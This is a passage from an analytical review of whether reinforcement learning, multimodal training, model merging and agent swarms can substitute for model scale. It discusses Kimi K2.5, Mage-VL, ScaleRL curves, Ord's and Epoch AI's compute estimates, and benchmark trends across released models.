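The model then applied its programming skills to pictures. When asked what share of a pie chart was green or blue, it wrote a program that counted the pixels of each colour and answered 54.1%. It had presumably learned to connect pictures with words in pretraining and to write such programs from text, so it could combine these skills without an example of the whole task. The method was not fully reliable, because the model sometimes ignored the image. Moonshot reports that fine-tuning on both text and images did much worse in preliminary experiments,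 possibly because good visual examples were scarce, but gives no figures for this comparison.

In *Mage-VL* (July 2026), Microsoft's Mage Team compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning on images, in a small experiment separate from its main model. One model trained on visual instructions, and the other on an equal number of tokens of mathematics and programming text. Both had already trained on images, and both then went through the same kind of visual reinforcement learning. The table gives their average scores on 24 benchmarks that all involve images.

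| Type of benchmark | Text instructions, then RL | Visual instructions, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| General questions about images (9) | 64.37 | 63.73 |
| Visual reasoning (9) | 41.33 | 33.42 |
| Charts and text in images (4) | 59.43 | 49.92 |
| Diagrams and counting (2) | 56.88 | 50.50 |
| All 24 | 54.28 | 48.96 |

The model prepared with text scored higher than the other model on 19 benchmarks and reached its best performance after about half as many steps of reinforcement learning. Its advantage was mostly in reasoning and charts. It scored 27 points higher on one chart benchmark, but its average advantage would still be about 4.4 points without that benchmark. It scored 7 points lower on questions about everyday photographs.

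This supports Moonshot's finding that text can prepare a model for visual tasks. It does not show that text is better than images in general, because the examples differed in content as well as modality. Mathematics and programming solutions contain long chains of reasoning that ordinary visual instructions may lack, and equally detailed visual examples might have worked as well. The Mage Team published no scores for the visually prepared model before reinforcement learning, so the two models' gains from it cannot be compared. The text-prepared model already averaged 48.41 before reinforcement learning, almost the visually prepared model's final score, so part of its advantage may have come from a better start and not from learning more during reinforcement learning.

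### Higher text scores after visual training

Moonshot's most surprising claim concerns the opposite direction, from images to text. After fine-tuning K2.5, the company trained it by reinforcement learning on three kinds of visual task: locating and counting objects, reading charts and documents, and solving mathematics and science problems that require a picture. Rewards were based on checking the model's answers. In a counting task, for example, the reward depended on how far the model's count was from the true number.

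Scores on three text-only benchmarks then rose.

| Benchmark | Before visual RL | After visual RL |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (questions in many subjects) | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| LongBench v2 (questions about long documents) | 56.7% | 58.9% |

Chance could explain some of these gains but not all of them. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so a gain of 2.1 points is about four more correct answers. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000, so its gain of 1.7 points is about 200 more correct answers, too many to attribute to luck in answering. At the least, visual reinforcement learning did not damage these text abilities, which is valuable for a developer who wants one model for both text and visual tasks.

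It is unclear whether the images caused the improvement. Moonshot suggests that practice in extracting information from pictures made the model more certain on text questions that need similar skills, such as counting. But the model also wrote out its reasoning in words during this training, and some of the problems were in mathematics and science, so it might have improved just as much by practising on text problems. Earlier experiments showed that reinforcement learning on text alone can raise scores by improving how a model recalls facts or checks its work.

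A control model that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on text alone would help to separate these explanations, but *Kimi K2.5* describes no such model. Neither its test of when to introduce images during training nor its final round of training, which mixed text and visual problems, had a text-only version. Kimi K2.5 also had far more pretraining than Kimi K2 Thinking, which confounds the comparison between them.

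Another experiment in the same report makes the alternative explanation more plausible. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to teach Kimi K2 Thinking to give shorter answers, and in one version trained it only on mathematics and programming problems. The model's answers also became shorter on GPQA and MMLU-Pro. This experiment can't replace the missing control, because it aimed to save tokens and accuracy fell slightly. But it shows that habits learned through reinforcement learning without images can carry over to these two benchmarks.

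The evidence for transfer from images to text is therefore weak. It consists of one before-and-after comparison, which the developer made on a model with over a trillion parameters. Even if the effect is real, it might not occur in a small model.

### How to separate images from extra practice

A better experiment would start with four copies of the same fine-tuned model and treat each differently:

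1. The first copy receives no further training.
2. The second receives reinforcement learning on ordinary text problems.
3. The third receives reinforcement learning on problems with images.
4. The fourth receives the third copy's problems, with each image replaced by an exact description, such as the table of numbers behind a chart.

All four copies would then take the same text-only tests. If the third and fourth improved equally, the images would have added nothing beyond the problems. If the third improved more, the images would be the likely cause. A developer could compare the second and third copies to see which kind of training is the better use of compute.

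The three trained copies would need the same number of attempts and roughly the same number of generated tokens. Their problems should also be about equally hard for the model at the start, since a model learns little from problems it always or never solves. This matters particularly for the fourth copy, because a description can make a problem easier by giving the model information it would otherwise have to get from the picture. Researchers would also need to repeat each run several times, because the expected differences are only about 2 points.

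This experiment would still not show whether images in pretraining and later reinforcement learning achieve more together than separately. For that, researchers need models with neither, with each alone and with both. If S is a model's score on text-only tests, the extra benefit of the combination is

S(both) − S(images only) − S(RL only) + S(neither)

Suppose a model trained with neither images nor reinforcement learning scores 60. Adding only images raises the score to 61, adding only reinforcement learning raises it to 70, and adding both raises it to 74. If the separate gains of 1 and 10 points simply added up, the score would be 71, so combining the methods adds another 3 points. A score of 71 would mean that both methods were useful but neither made the other more effective. Moonshot's report does not contain the scores needed for this calculation. Kimi K2 Thinking was not trained on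 images, but it also had only about half as much pretraining as K2.5, and the report does not give its scores before reinforcement learning.

### Agent Swarm

K2.5's Agent Swarm combines reinforcement learning with a composite system led by an orchestrator. The orchestrator writes instructions for each of the sub-agents, which work at the same time. Each sub-agent keeps its own working notes and returns only its results, so the orchestrator does not have to read every page the sub-agents read.

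Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and used earlier copies of the model, with frozen weights, as sub-agents. If it had trained them all together, a correct final answer would have rewarded every sub-agent, including any that had made mistakes. Keeping the sub-agents fixed let Moonshot concentrate the training on how to divide the work.

For a task x and the system's solution y, the reward had three parts:

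r(x, y) = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

r_perf measures the quality of the final result. The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it tended to settle into doing everything itself. That term alone would encourage it to create sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards sub-tasks that the sub-agents complete. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end the reward depended only on the quality of the result.

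The system scored higher than a single K2.5 agent on three search benchmarks. WideSearch uses item-level F1, which combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system found.

| Benchmark | One agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.8% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The gain of nearly 18 points on BrowseComp overstates the benefit of using a swarm. The single agent failed automatically whenever its notes outgrew the amount of text it could handle. When Moonshot let it discard its history at that point and continue, it scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm. Moonshot's own benchmark also favours the swarm, because the company designed the tasks to reward parallel work.

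On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score at least three times as fast as one agent, and sometimes more than four times as fast. That doesn't mean it used less compute. Moonshot limits "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, and they take 20, 30 and 50 steps, the total is 101 steps but only 51 critical ones. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each sub-agent up to 100, so a large team could use far more compute than one agent.

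Moonshot reports that accuracy on the training tasks rose as the orchestrator learned, which suggests that reinforcement learning helped. But *Kimi K2.5* gives no benchmark scores for the same swarm with an orchestrator without this training, or for one agent with the same total number of steps. The first comparison would measure what reinforcement learning added to the composite system, and the second would show whether dividing the work is better than letting one agent search longer.

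## Fitted curves of how each route depends on size and compute

Most of the experiments so far compared models with and without some addition at one size or a few. When researchers have results for many sizes or compute budgets, they can fit a curve to them and estimate how much more a method would achieve with a larger model or more training. The curves suggest that all three routes add to the benefits of size but do not replace it. With both reinforcement learning and merging, performance approaches a limit that depends on the model and is better for larger models. Models trained on images need about as much extra compute for each improvement as text models do.

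### A ceiling for each model

How far can reinforcement learning take a model of fixed size? Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question, where a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor. They combined existing techniques into a training recipe called ScaleRL and found that the model's success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

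R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that are correct after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, which the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

A model with R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.60 and B = 1 would have a success rate of 0.45 at C_mid, 0.57 at ten times that compute and 0.597 at a hundred times. The first tenfold increase adds about 12 percentage points, and the next adds only 2.4. With B = 2, the model would reach 0.597 at ten times C_mid instead of a hundred, but its ceiling would still be 0.60.

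In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours, testing it every 100 steps on 1,000 problems held out of training. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the second half followed the curve closely, levelling off near 0.65. Three repetitions of a shorter run gave ceilings that varied by no more than 0.015 either way, so the researchers treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

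The training recipe also affects the ceiling. With an earlier version of the recipe, higher numerical precision in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. A developer can therefore raise the ceiling without adding parameters, although longer answers take more compute each time someone uses the model.

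The researchers also applied the same recipe to Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, and its ceiling was much higher. Scout passed the 8-billion-parameter model's result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. If the fitted curves are right, no amount of further training with this recipe and these problems would bring the smaller model level with Scout. However, the comparison leaves out pretraining compute, and the two models differ in design as well as size. The formula has no term for the number of parameters, so it can't predict the ceiling of a model that nobody has trained.

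### Whether the gains level off

Some researchers fit a simpler formula, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount:

R(C) = R₀ + b log(C/C_ref)

Here R₀ is the success rate at a reference level of compute, C_ref, and b sets the slope. This log-linear formula has no ceiling, so it must eventually predict a success rate above 100%. Over a short range it can look just like the S-shaped curve. The table compares the curve from the example above with a straight line that has the same value and slope at C_mid.

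| Compute | S-shaped curve | Log-linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| C_mid | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 2 × C_mid | 0.500 | 0.502 |
| 10 × C_mid | 0.573 | 0.623 |
| 100 × C_mid | 0.597 | 0.795 |

The predictions differ by 0.002 at twice the compute, far less than the noise between training runs, and by 20 percentage points at a hundred times the compute. A researcher who can only double the length of a run may therefore be unable to tell which formula is right.

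In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried both formulas on a model with 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy on mathematics and another on mathematics and programming, fitted the curves to the first 200 steps and then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. Over the remaining steps, the copy trained on mathematics alone followed the straight line more closely. The copy trained on both subjects levelled off, and the S-shaped curve predicted its average score better. Predictions for both copies were reliable on mathematics benchmarks but less so on programming and planning.

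Cheng and colleagues also derived both formulas from a simplified theory in which reinforcement learning changes how often a model chooses each of several strategies. In that theory, both formulas are approximations that hold over a limited range of compute, so a good fit over such a range is no evidence that either would hold if compute increased a thousandfold. The straight line may fit well because the model is still far from its ceiling.

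### Ord's comparison with inference and pretraining

Developers can spend extra compute on reinforcement learning, on pretraining, or on inference, which means running the trained model to produce answers. Toby Ord, whose argument about the little information in a reward appears in the theory section, has estimated how these compare. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), begins with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, the mathematics contest, over a hundredfold range of compute:

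- A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%.
- A hundred times more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to about 66%.

On a logarithmic scale, the slope for reinforcement learning is about half the slope for inference. Matching the gain from 100 times more inference (two tenfold increases) therefore takes about four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times more. A later OpenAI chart of the training of o1 and its successor o3 supports this estimate, showing that a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

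Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, estimated that a hundredfold increase in training compute improves a system about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference. A thousandfold increase is three tenfold increases, so reinforcement learning would need six, or a million times more compute, to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining. Each of OpenAI's early GPT models used roughly a hundred times more pretraining compute than the one before.

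These returns are poor, but scaling up reinforcement learning has still been worthwhile because developers started with so little of it that large increases added little to total compute. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. Ten times as much would have raised total training compute by only about a third. Once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining, ten times more of it makes the total 5.5 times larger. According to Ord, a chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 was already using equal amounts for the two by July 2025. Ord concluded in November 2025 that one or two more jumps from reinforcement learning might be possible with little added compute, but not another millionfold increase, which would take several years of the whole world's electricity.

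Ord also argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by making longer answers useful. He compared a version of Anthropic's Claude from before reasoning training with a reasoning model probably derived from that version. With the same number of tokens, the reasoning model did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from using about 30 times as many tokens. If this is typical, most of the gain from reinforcement learning depends on using more compute for each answer.

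### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with much of this but doubts the figure of 10,000, which comes from slopes read off a few points on company charts. Outsiders don't know the details of the training, and small differences in how the charts are read change the estimate a great deal. Taken literally, a rise from 33% to 66% for a hundredfold increase in compute implies that a 60-point rise takes about 4,300 times more compute, not 10,000.

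The training method could make an even larger difference. Epoch AI notes that in the work of Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as GRPO's, the algorithm DeepSeek used, though both were measured at much lower compute than OpenAI's curves. If better methods doubled the slope in OpenAI's charts, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning would match a hundredfold increase in inference, and a thousandfold increase would match a hundredfold increase in pretraining. The estimate of a million would then be a thousand times too high. OpenAI may have had little reason to make its early reinforcement learning efficient, since it was a small part of the total cost.

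Epoch AI also points out that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that no amount of inference made possible before, so no exchange rate between reinforcement learning and inference applies to them. It acknowledges that these tasks often require long outputs, so the user still pays for a lot of inference.

That cost may fall. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the price fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability generally falls five- to tenfold each year. At the fastest rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it might cost $500 two years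 later.

Ord's estimates largely concern what it takes to advance the best models, while Epoch AI's trend largely concerns how quickly existing abilities become cheap. Both can be right, in which case each new ability would start out expensive and then become affordable. The fall in cost also depends partly on size, because one of its causes is distillation, which requires someone to train a more capable model first. Epoch AI adds that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and may do better on benchmarks than in practice, so the real fall in cost could be slower.

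### Adding specialists or enlarging the base

Wang and colleagues, whose comparison of merging with joint training appears earlier, also fitted a formula for how a merged model's prediction loss depends on the size of the base and the number of specialists. They released it in September 2025:

L(N, k) = L* + B/N^β + A/(N^γ (k + b))

N is the number of parameters in billions, and k is the number of specialists merged. The first two terms form a floor, the loss that would remain however many specialists were added. Within that floor, L* would remain even with a very large base model, while B/N^β shrinks as the base model grows. The last term shrinks roughly as 1/k because the weight changes that the specialists do not share partly cancel, as errors do when predictions are averaged. The constant b is a small correction, and γ allows the last term to shrink with N as well.

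For biology questions and plain averaging, the fitted constants are L* = 0.639, B = 0.620, β = 0.372, A = 0.159, b = 0.023 and γ practically zero. The table gives the losses calculated from these constants, to compare the two ways of improving a model.

| Specialists merged | 7-billion base | 14-billion base | 32-billion base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.095 | 1.026 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 1.018 | 0.949 | 0.888 |
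| 5 | 0.971 | 0.902 | 0.841 |
| 9 | 0.957 | 0.888 | 0.827 |
| No limit | 0.939 | 0.871 | 0.809 |

Going from one specialist to two lowers the loss by 0.077, slightly more than the reduction from doubling the base from 7 to 14 billion parameters. After the second specialist, enlarging the base lowers the loss more than adding specialists does. Going from five specialists to nine lowers the loss by only 0.014, while doubling the base still lowers it by 0.068. A 14-billion-parameter model made from three specialists would have a loss of 0.923, which a 7-billion-parameter model could not reach with any number of specialists.

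Merging can still replace some size. With nine specialists, the 7-billion-parameter model has a slightly lower loss than the 32-billion-parameter model with one. But this comparison overstates the benefit of merging, because the formula averages over every possible choice of specialists. With k = 1, the model answering biology questions has usually been trained on another subject, such as geometry or programming. A developer who wanted a biology model would pick the biology specialist and could expect a lower loss than the table shows.

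Measured losses across all nine subjects show the same pattern. Increasing the number of specialists from one to nine lowered the average loss by 9.5% for a base of 0.5 billion parameters and by 12.8% for one of 32 billion. With nine specialists, moving from the smaller base to the larger one lowered the average loss by 42%, though this took 64 times as many parameters. Merging therefore still helps with larger bases, and in most subjects the two improvements add up.

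The formula describes loss, not the ability to solve problems. Wang and colleagues found that benchmark scores also improved and then levelled off, sometimes earlier than loss did. In one set of tests, the scores levelled off after about three specialists. They do not claim that these scores follow the same formula.

### When two modalities stop competing

The idea that a network must reach a certain size before modalities help each other goes back at least to Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*. They ran more than 250 experiments with models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters. The data came in seven types, including text, images, speech, computer code and written descriptions of molecules. For a model trained on equal amounts of two types, they fitted

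L = (average loss of two separate models) − S + A/N^α + B/D^β

S is the synergy, a constant benefit from what the two types of data have in common. The last two terms measure competition for the network's limited parameters, N, and training tokens, D. Competition shrinks as the model and its data grow, so the joint model eventually does better than the separate ones if S is positive.

Suppose synergy gives a benefit of 0.05, and competition imposes a penalty of 0.10 at 1 billion parameters that halves with every tenfold increase in size. The two balance at 10 billion parameters, and larger models benefit from combining modalities. For speech and text, Aghajanyan and colleagues predicted from smaller models that competition would disappear at 30 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They trained a model of that size, and it did better than separate speech and text models.

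This prediction was successful, but it is limited evidence about growth without scale. Training one model on both datasets takes about as much compute as training two models of the same size, one on each dataset, since 6N(D₁ + D₂) = 6ND₁ + 6ND₂. At the balance point, a developer gets both abilities from half as many total parameters, for the same training compute. The formula also describes the average loss over both types of data, so it can't show whether adding speech made the model better at text.

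The existence of a balance point is also partly built into the formula. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that it follows from treating synergy as a constant while competition shrinks. If S is positive, the formula guarantees a balance point, and the experiments determine where it lies. But synergy might also shrink in larger models, for instance because they have already learned from text most of what the other data would teach them.

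A single synergy term also cannot express the finding from the pretraining experiments above that text helps with images more than images help with text. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) instead fits a separate coefficient for each modality's effect on every other modality. It also accounts for unequal amounts of data and for data repeated during training.

### Compute requirements of native multimodal models

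Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, asked whether models trained on images from the start improve with compute at a different rate from text models. They trained 457 models with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters. The best loss for each compute budget C, averaged over three types of data, fell as C^(−0.049), compared with C^(−0.048) for GPT-3, a text model. Ten times the compute thus lowered the loss by about 11% for both.

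The exponent differed between types of data. Ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 13% on image captions, 10% on documents that mix text with images, and 9% on plain text. The faster improvement on captions agrees with the padding experiment, where the benefit of having the picture grew with compute. When Shukor and colleagues changed the proportions of the training data, the overall exponent stayed between −0.046 and −0.049, so adding images does not seem to make models less dependent on compute.

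An equal slope does not rule out a one-time gain, because two lines can be parallel with one lower than the other. Shukor and colleagues did not test for such a gain, since they compared multimodal models only with each other, not with text-only models trained on the same text. They also treated the whole loss as reducible when fitting their exponents, which is why the exponents are much smaller than the 0.18 given for reducible loss at the start.

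They mainly compared two ways of building the network. In early fusion, image patches go almost directly into the main network, while in late fusion they first pass through a separate vision encoder. Early fusion did slightly better in small models, but the difference disappeared as the models grew. Early fusion is also simpler, and its best model needed somewhat fewer parameters for the same compute budget. Replacing the standard network with a mixture of experts improved results more, using the same inference compute, but it added parameters that are inactive for any given token.

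Shukor and colleagues found that the best amount of data grows at almost the same rate for captions and plain text, whereas Tong and colleagues found that images need much more data as models grow. One likely reason is that Shukor's models only read images and wrote text, while Tong's also had to generate images.

### How far to trust the curves

The predicted ceiling can depend more on the formula than on the data. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of their longest run, leaving out the very beginning, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out more of the beginning lowered the predicted ceiling to 0.74. An S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times, close to the actual result. They had chosen the S-shaped curve partly because of results like these, so the best evidence for it is that it also predicted later results.

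Those predictions extrapolated over fairly short distances. In the longest run of the 8-billion-parameter model, the fitted curve extended to twice the compute used to fit it, and in the run with Scout it extended to 2.8 times. The speech and text model had about 4.5 times as many parameters as the largest model used for fitting. Ord's millionfold figure extrapolates much further, since the widest chart behind it covers a 10,000-fold range. It also relies on a straight line continuing where ScaleRL's curve would bend.

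The test problems also often resemble the training problems. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to results on mathematics problems from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, success on these problems kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stopped improving. Larger batches avoided this, and the longest run also improved steadily on AIME. Still, a smooth curve on familiar problems does not guarantee progress on different ones, as Cheng and colleagues found with programming and planning.

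A large number of data points can also make a curve look better supported than it is. The curve for the 8-billion-parameter model was fitted to about 75 tests, but they all came from one training run, in which each result is close to the one before. Wang and colleagues tested 10,866 merged models, but all of them were combinations of 63 separately trained specialists, the same nine at each of seven base sizes. If the biology specialist turned out badly at one size, half of the possible combinations at that size would include it.

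None of these formulas covers pretraining and reinforcement learning together. Khatri and colleagues call combining the two the natural next step, and Cheng and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that have begun to relate the gains from reinforcement learning to model size and pretraining. A developer needs a combined formula to decide how to split a fixed budget between a larger model and longer reinforcement learning on a smaller one.

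## What released models show

Most of the controlled experiments used models far smaller than the best commercial ones. Comparisons of released models include the largest systems, but they are weak evidence about causes because a developer may change the training data, the network's design, the amount of reinforcement learning and the number of parameters all at once between releases. Developers also often publish little about any of these changes.

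### Compute and capability across releases

Epoch AI combines scores from nearly 40 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table lists training compute estimates from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* beside index scores that Epoch AI published with data up to September 2026.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
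|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 130.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 141.8 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 146.9 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 140.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |

Kimi K2 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4 with about a seventh of the training compute. Grok 4 was trained with over seven times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored 3 points lower. Developers clearly learned to get more from a given amount of compute, but the table does not show whether they did so through reinforcement learning, better data, or training on the outputs of other models.

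Some of the compute figures are also very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that data on training compute are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 is 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 differ even more. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, puts its pretraining at ten times GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A commenter's estimate in *How to update if pre-training is dead* implies 3 to 6 × 10²⁶. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷, roughly 20 times the lowest figure.

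### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model, but it did not do so with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. GPT-5 still scored 12 points higher on the index.

Epoch AI's explanation is post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With the methods behind reasoning models, tripling the small post-training budget became at least as useful as tripling the large pretraining one. In Epoch AI's example, a model takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training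 could produce the same performance at about a ninth of the total cost. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving in pretraining a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the problems to train on, while competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in programming. If so, OpenAI chose a smaller training run because of temporary limits, and its choice does not show that size had stopped mattering.

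With GPT-4.5, more pretraining worked about as well as before, but it was no longer the best way to spend the money. tmychow used the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, which have between 1 and 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 was on or above that trend. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. GPT-4.5 was also expensive to use, at 15 times GPT-4o's price per input token according to *GPT 4.5*.

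GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern in which the largest training runs did not always produce the best models. In September 2025, Epoch AI observed that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, although the largest training runs had been growing fivefold a year.

These figures cover only the final training run, and the saving may disappear when other compute is included. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Epoch AI also leaves open whether to count the compute used to train larger models that generate training data for smaller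 ones.

Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later, but testing the prediction requires a reliable figure for its training compute.

### The gain from reasoning training

Some developers have released two versions of a model with the same number of parameters, one of them trained to reason at length. These pairs are the closest thing to a controlled comparison among released models. In every pair in the table, the reasoning version scored well above the other on Epoch AI's index, and their 90% confidence intervals do not overlap.

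| Standard version | Score | Reasoning version | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | 5.5 |

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 18% more total training compute than V3. The pairs are still imperfect experiments. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on written examples as well as using reinforcement learning, and it had partly trained V3 on outputs from an earlier reasoning model. The reasoning versions also generally write longer answers.

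Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning counterparts. Epoch AI based the estimates on an S-shaped curve fitted to benchmark scores and pretraining compute for OpenAI's older models. On a set of difficult science questions, o1 did as well as GPT-4o would have done with about nine times the pretraining compute. Estimates of this multiple, called the compute-equivalent gain, ranged from 1 to 100 across several models and three benchmarks in science and mathematics, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

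About half of that gain came from longer answers. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both with and without extended thinking, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It assumed that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added. The training and the extended thinking contributed about equally. Their effects multiply, so if the total gain is 10 times, each contributes about 3.2 times. Even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one. Extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20.

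The gain also varies by subject. Reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked. They showed little improvement, for example, in creative writing, which is hard to score automatically, and in guessing where someone took a photograph. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to contain tasks with checkable answers, where reasoning models do best, so a benchmark average may exaggerate the benefit in ordinary use.

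### Faster progress since 2024

If reasoning training helps that much, overall progress should have sped up. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best index score at each date from late 2021 to December 2025. The slope rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, or about 1.9 times as steep (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1).

The estimated date of the change does not match the release of reasoning models well. The best estimate is 8 April 2024, and the interval around it ends on 19 August. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September. However, the two fitted lines had to meet, so the fit could not represent a sudden jump. If reasoning models caused a jump, the fitted slope would have had to steepen before it to reach the higher scores.

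Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found evidence of such a jump. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later results. On three measures, a pair of unconnected lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. In the update with data to September 2026, the leading reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the leading non-reasoning models by 6. The two lines were about 4.7 points apart in September 2024, a little less than the 5.5 to 6.6 points between the paired models above.

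Adding reasoning training to existing models could therefore account for the jump. Sustaining the faster progress afterwards would also require continuing improvement, such as more reinforcement learning or better training problems for each new model. Epoch AI points out that developers also began using more compute per answer in the same months, and that several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well. The line for non-reasoning models ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so it doesn't show how such models would have improved since.

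The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It is based on WeirdML, a programming test in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. This may be because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task, but there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming.

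### Small models that reason well

Several very small models also do well in mathematics. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) introduces VibeThinker-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and calls for "a necessary re-evaluation of Scaling Law assumptions". Its developers attribute the model's performance to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that encourage varied solutions. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) applies the same approach to a model twice as large and claims that it reasons nearly as well as first-tier systems.

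Both models were clearly weak in broad knowledge. *VibeThinker-3B* acknowledges that large general models remain well ahead on benchmarks that require a lot of facts. A likely reason is that one method of solving equations works on many problems, while each additional fact has to be stored in the network. A small reasoning model can therefore replace a much larger one for competition mathematics, but not for general question answering.

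*MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang and Liu, 2025) describes a 950-million-parameter model that scored 15.5% on AIME, the mathematics contest, while two larger models trained on openly available data scored 0.6% and 0.3%. A member of the team compares the model with Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B in the essay *Sub-Billion Reasoning Didn't Start with RL*.

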